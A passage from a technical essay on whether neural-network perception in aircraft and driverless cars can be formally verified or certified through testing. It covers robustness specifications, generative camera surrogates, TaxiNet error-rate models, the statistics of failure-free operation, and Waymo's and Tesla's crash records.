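The condition does not require c to be right. Suppose a crude detector reports a pedestrian when the centre of the picture is at least 0.1 brighter than the edges, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a night photograph of someone in a dark coat, the centre has brightness 0.20 and the edges 0.22, so the detector reports nobody. With ε = 0.02, the centre can rise to 0.22 and the edges can fall to 0.20, which makes the centre only 0.02 brighter. That is less than 0.1, so a verifier would prove that the wrong answer is robust.

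Researchers can avoid this by using only photographs that people have labelled and the network classifies correctly. The labels then serve as the specification, an approach that *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls "data-as-specification" and criticises. The proof covers only those photographs and near-copies of them. If the pedestrian takes one step, pixels at the figure's edge change from coat to pavement, and the proof does not cover the new picture.

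Changes in the weather fall outside it too. A simple model of light fog mixes each pixel with a little white:

x = 0.9p + 0.1

A dark pixel rises from 0.20 to 0.28, a change about ten times the 2/255 limit in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. A verifier could treat the thickness of this fog as an extra input and cover the whole range, although real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. No such formula turns a photograph of a familiar car into one of a vehicle not yet designed. Dust on the lens or a sticker on a road sign, two of Green's examples, changes a few pixels a lot, which local robustness does not cover either.

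Other researchers have looked for a substitute for the missing definition. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposed using a driving simulator. The simulator records where it placed each pedestrian, so a proof could cover every scene it can generate. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead trains a second network to recognise stop signs. Engineers can then require the driving network to brake whenever the second network detects one. But if the second network misses a sign with a sticker on it, the driving network may also fail to brake for it and still satisfy the requirement.

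### Proofs with a stand-in for the camera

An aircraft's position on a taxiway is much easier to specify than a pedestrian, because surveyors can measure it. Every image therefore has a right answer, and the remaining problem is to describe which images the camera could take at each position. Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line.

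Sydney Katz (not the Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues studied a much smaller network for the same task in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). It took greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. They replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make realistic images by competing with a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator took the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centre line fall.

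Katz and colleagues joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing verification tools. They proved that if an aircraft starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway and settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To check how well these matched the training images, the team found the generated image closest to each training image. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. But all the training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. The team also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because the generator drew odd artefacts near the limits, which was sensible but changed what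 the theorem covers.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the extra numbers. Their image model draws one picture for each physical state, and they trained it so that the controller responds to the picture much as it would to a real image. This tightens the bounds. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, they settled all but about 8% of the starting states within a fixed computing budget. The proofs now depend on the assumption that a given state always looks the same, which is reasonable for a simple simulated cart but not for a road in changing light.

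The most advanced result so far concerns emergency braking. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from 32×32-pixel images, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. The benchmark divides starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Earlier researchers had used a GAN to simulate the camera and left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided all of them, using about 1,040 hours of GPU time. They then built a better model for colour images, with physical quantities such as lighting as its extra inputs.

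| Image model | Similarity to simulator images (1 = identical) | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 0.45 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour model with physical inputs | 0.82 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The unsafe cells are weak evidence against the controller, because nearly a third of the starting states are too close and too fast for any controller to stop in time, according to the benchmark's braking figures. Nearly all the undecided cells are ones the team had not yet analysed.

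The complete result is less impressive than it looks, because the GAN's images have roughly the right brightness but lose the structure of the scene. The colour model is much more faithful, and its physical inputs let an engineer state which lighting conditions a proof covers, but the team had to replace the benchmark's distance-reading network with one that was easier to verify. The tool proved only 10 cells in ten hours with the original network, compared with 120 with the replacement, but the original read distances more than twice as accurately. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces", and they have measured the similarity only on simulated images.

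### Error rates in place of images

The full TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran the network on 11,108 images and counted its mistakes instead of trying to model the images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network gave the right heading category for 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5%). It reported a turn to one side for 30.4% and to the other for 2.1%.

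These percentages replace the camera and the network. At each step, the aircraft model draws a reading at random with these probabilities, the controller responds to it, and a model checker computes the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. The method works for a network of any size, but its result is a probability based on measured error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the test images must be representative and conditions must not change.

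The model also draws each reading independently of the last, although consecutive images are nearly identical. Suppose the network misreads the heading 30% of the time, and five wrong readings in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a shadow causes the error and stays in view, the chance could be close to 30%.

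Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, improved the method by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The team then calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it started on the line and pointing straight.

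| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One average error rate for all images | 30.7% |

The average error rate is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Separate error rates correct this, but only for conditions that someone thought to distinguish. Even the lowest error rate is far above what aviation allows for a critical function.

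### Specifying the whole system instead

The taxiing and braking proofs specify what the vehicle must do, and leave the correct reading of an image undefined. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argued for this approach. They wrote that specifying a learned component is hard, and "perhaps even impossible" for tasks that amount to imitating human judgment, but that it may also be unnecessary. An engineer can instead require a car to keep a minimum distance, D, from everything around it:

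distance between the car and any object ≥ D, at all times while the car is moving

This condition does not involve pixels or the network, and it allows harmless mistakes. If the network labels a cyclist as a pedestrian but the car still stops, the car has met its specification.

The objection is that the difficulty moves into the model of the environment. To prove that the car keeps its distance, a verifier has to know what the camera will show when a pedestrian steps out, which again requires specifying what pedestrians look like. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there are no established methods for modelling the wide range of real images a system might encounter. Seshia and colleagues themselves list modelling the environment as their first challenge, and say that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all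 the variables.

The change still helps with testing. On a test track or in an accident report, engineers can agree on whether a car came too close to someone without agreeing on what a pedestrian looks like. The objection is correct for proofs, however. The specification of the whole car is short and clear, but nobody has a model of a city street that could support a proof that the car meets it.

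Seshia and colleagues, like Ammann, would have the system monitor the proof's assumptions while it runs. This could work for lighting, since a light sensor can detect that a taxiway is darker than the proof allows. Monitoring the main assumption behind the image models, that the real camera produces images like theirs, is much harder because the monitor would have to recognise an unfamiliar scene, which is itself a perception task.

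### Extra sensors and marked runways

A radar can detect solid objects without identifying them, so engineers can specify its task as reporting the distance to anything that reflects more than a given amount of energy. This specification covers much of what emergency braking needs, but less of what is needed for decisions that depend on what the object is.

Extra sensors also reduce the error rate, though often by less than they would if their errors were independent. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million. If the radar instead misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case in 10,000.

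The TaxiNet and braking proofs each rely on a single camera, so they do not test this kind of redundancy. The closest example is a check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet, which rejects suspicious images and reads the camera again. About 82% of the images passed, and the network was more accurate on those. If each new reading had an independent 18% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would happen fewer than four times in 100 million. But a second image taken a moment later in the same fog will probably be rejected for the same reason as the first.

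Restricting the surroundings helps more directly. Runway markings have standard dimensions, so geometry can replace a trained image model. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears

u = fX/Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 533, the edge of a marking 0.15 m to the side and 2 m ahead appears 40 pixels from the centre.

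In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) used this geometry to generate images of a small-scale set of runway markings from more than five million camera positions and angles. They then had a network estimate the camera's location from each image. The largest position error was 1,963 mm, and they added 70 mm to cover positions between those tested. The certified error limits are 2,033 mm for position and about 31 degrees for angle, for a camera 1.2 to 4 m from the markings.

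These limits are too loose to be useful. If the position error is a straight-line distance, a program that ignored the camera and always guessed the middle of the permitted region would be off by at most about 1,640 mm or 20 degrees. The network usually does far better than its guarantee, with median errors of 128 mm and 2.5 degrees. For a road sign with a simpler shape, the certified limits were 434 mm and 22 degrees, about half the maximum error of such a guess.

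The method's main advantage is its concrete assumptions. The markings must be flat, fully in view and of the expected shape, and noise and background clutter may alter only a limited number of pixels. An inspector can check the paint before a flight, which is easier than judging whether a GAN is faithful. Snow or worn paint could break the assumptions, and TaxiNet's poor results in the dark show that painted lines alone do not make a network reliable. Geng and colleagues note that geometric methods work well for landing on runways and keeping to lanes but struggle in unstructured surroundings, where no standard fixes the size and shape of what the camera sees.

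## Whether testing and service records can stand in for proof

Engineers who cannot prove a perception network safe can still run it on real streets and count the crashes. If it runs long enough without a dangerous failure, the record might justify using it.

### How many failure-free hours it takes

Suppose a system fails in any given hour with probability p, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, testers need a clean run so long that a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of managing it:

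e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 2 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These are the rates aviation allows for minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failures. Testing alone could plausibly support the rates for minor and major failures, which fits the regulators' plan to introduce learned components first at Levels C and D. One failure during the test raises the amount of testing required from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

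The formula assumes that the software does not change, that the conditions of use stay the same, and that somebody notices every failure. It also assumes that the hours are independent, which is easy to get wrong. The Boeing 787's generator fault appeared only after 248 days of continuous power, so a thousand units running for 100 days each would have logged 2.4 million hours without revealing it.

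More testing also cannot improve a network. If the runway detector from the earlier example fails on 0.5% of images, a larger test will only measure that failure rate more precisely.

### The arguments from 1993

Two well-known papers made this case about conventional software in 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

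Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 bugs were removed. But each remaining bug shows up more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

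The other shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

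Testing also can't show that versions fail as independently as required. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Networks trained on similar images could also fail on the same inputs.

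Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University London also considered other evidence, including good engineering practice, and concluded that even all of it combined would often fall short by several orders of magnitude. They summarize aviation's approach as one in which regulators demand a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

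In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulator was accurate and whether the program that checked the answers was correct. They also rejected the fixed limits others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

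They argue that careful development and proof are evidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. If engineers are 99% sure that it has none, they can be at least 99% sure that a software fault will never cause a dangerous failure, however long the system runs. Engineers can make this argument for a small kernel but not for a perception network, because everyone expects the network to make some mistakes.

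Aviation guidance quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* offers no method for predicting software reliability, because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing cannot in practice show that failure rates are low enough for avionics.

### How much prior evidence helps

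The zero-failure formula ignores everything engineers know about a system before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify such detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. An assessor states only a confidence, θ, that the failure rate is at or below some design goal, ε. The method then assumes the worst about the remaining probability by placing it just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

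θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Zhao and colleagues apply this to deaths on the road. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the design goal is a rate 100 times lower. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver takes:

| Confidence before testing that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Not used (zero-failure formula) | 275 million |
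| 10% | 476 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing to a quarter, while with weak evidence the assessor needs more miles than the simple formula gives. For aviation, the same 90% prior confidence would reduce the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 755 million, which is still 86,000 years on one machine. At 95% prior confidence, no testing is required, but only because the assessor already had the required confidence before the test.

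The method therefore relies mostly on evidence about the design. An assessor needs very good reasons to be 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these reasons could come from simple safety channels without machine learning, like the monitors in runtime assurance. The road test would then add to verification but could not replace it.

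The records also have to be detailed enough. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the log does not show whether braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record failures without distinguishing missed hazards from false alarms. Even assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

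### Certifying a network by sampling

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify neural networks statistically. A regulator would first announce an acceptable failure probability and the disturbances the network must tolerate, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. A tool called RoMA starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly disturbed copies, and for each copy records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed so that they do, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many photographs and adds a margin for sampling error.

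Making the regulator state the acceptable risk in public before the test is a good idea. The tools also work without access to the weights, and on the small ACAS Xu networks RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values. But Levy and Perl's main example is an emergency braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the method can't support that claim:

- **The bell curve.** A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average. A sample of 1,000 scores rarely extends much beyond three, so checking that it fits the curve reveals almost nothing about the part that matters.
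- **The sampling margin.** Under the inequality that gRoMA uses, a margin of t at 99% confidence takes ln(100)/(2t²) photographs. For t = 10⁻⁹ that is about 2.3 billion billion, or 73,000 years at a million photographs a second.
- **The starting photographs.** The test begins with photographs that the network gets right. A network that misses one pedestrian in 100 without any disturbance could still pass.
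- **The units.** The tools estimate errors per image, but the target is per hour. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour. If every error counted as a failure, the network could make only about one in 70 trillion images.

Levy and Perl present the braking example without measured results. They acknowledge that a certificate would not cover conditions outside the stated disturbances. The method could still help compare two networks or support a modest claim about sensor noise.

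### Waymo's record

For cars, the standard is the human driver. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. Waymo (2026) compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas, regardless of who was at fault. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened, and 82% fewer with any injury.

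By September the total had reached 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's percentage, unchanged since June. The reduction in serious crashes had risen to 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

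Chance has little effect on the injury figure. If the 841 avoided crashes are 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes and Waymo had about 185. Standard statistics for counts then give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 84% for the reduction.

Serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo's data page lists 47 fewer than expected up to March, which implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. Because the count is so small, the interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty about the human crash rate.

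These are the company's own figures. Waymo also produced a more detailed comparison over 56.7 million miles, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's research has passed peer review and includes a collaboration with the reinsurance company Swiss Re.

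Insurance claims suggest that newer cars don't fully explain Waymo's safety record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

The best independent evidence is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles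 in San Francisco* (2026). Austin was an exception to the overall result, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

These findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the roads where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time, so even a very low count would not prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

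Deaths have probably fallen along with injuries, but that is an extrapolation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that Waymo's reductions are larger for some types of crash than for others, so its remaining crashes are a different mix from those of human drivers, and that mix could be more or less deadly. Quartz adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence of how safely they would drive on a country road at night.

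### What a software update does to the record

Waymo's 271 million miles are not a test of one unchanged program. Strictly, every update sets the count in the zero-failure formula back to zero. How much this matters depends on how quickly the fleet can rebuild the evidence. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the first three months of 2026. At that pace, and using the human crash rates that its own comparisons imply, a new version could show that it beats human drivers after:

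| Outcome to avoid | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at early 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.8 | 0.8 million | 1–2 days |
| Crash with serious or fatal injury | 0.23 | 13 million | 3–4 weeks |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 16 months |

Waymo could therefore detect within days or weeks that an update had made injuries as common as they are with human drivers. It would have to leave the software unchanged for well over a year to do the same for deaths.

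Discarding the old record seems wasteful if the new version is probably better. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it an assessor can keep. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim under the 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs another 19 million, and with 80% confidence about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the strong evidence about the old design no longer applies directly to the new one.

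A change of surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provided about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. San Francisco's weaker result suggests that such caution is sensible.

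### Tesla and supervised driving

Tesla's driver-assistance record is harder to interpret because a person supervises the car. Templeton wrote in 2022 that more than 50,000 people were using the prototype of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced system, with no reports of serious accidents. He also called the software highly unreliable, but drivers could have prevented serious accidents by catching its mistakes.

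Suppose a car's driving software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000. The car then crashes once in a million miles. An update makes these mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver comes to trust the software and catches only nine in ten. The car now crashes once in 100,000 miles, ten times as often as before. The crash record doesn't show how the software would perform alone in either case.

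In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's older system. It reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had already sent a software update to about two million cars, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough.

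These findings show that supervision can fail with fatal results. But without the matching mileage, 13 crashes don't give a death rate, so they can't show whether drivers using Autopilot die more or less often than other drivers.

### Road and aviation standards compared

At an average of 30 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving, 1.09 per 100 million miles, is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 330 times the aviation limit for one catastrophic failure condition. If a driverless fleet cut deaths by 94%, its rate would still be about 20 times that limit.

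But the two figures measure different things. The road figure is a total that includes deaths caused by other drivers. Aviation's limit applies to each failure condition separately, and the original limit for all of them combined was 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each condition could also destroy an airliner full of people, while most fatal car crashes kill one or two.

A fleet could have a better overall safety record than human drivers even if all its deaths came from one fault, such as failing to detect people in wheelchairs. A standard that limits each failure condition would expose that fault, which a comparison of totals would miss. A car could also meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ for every listed failure and still crash more often than human drivers, because bad requirements made it stop abruptly for harmless objects and other cars ran into it.

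If an airliner relied on a runway detector to land in poor visibility, the detector would have to meet the aviation limit. Even a service record as good as Waymo's would be far too weak to show that it did.
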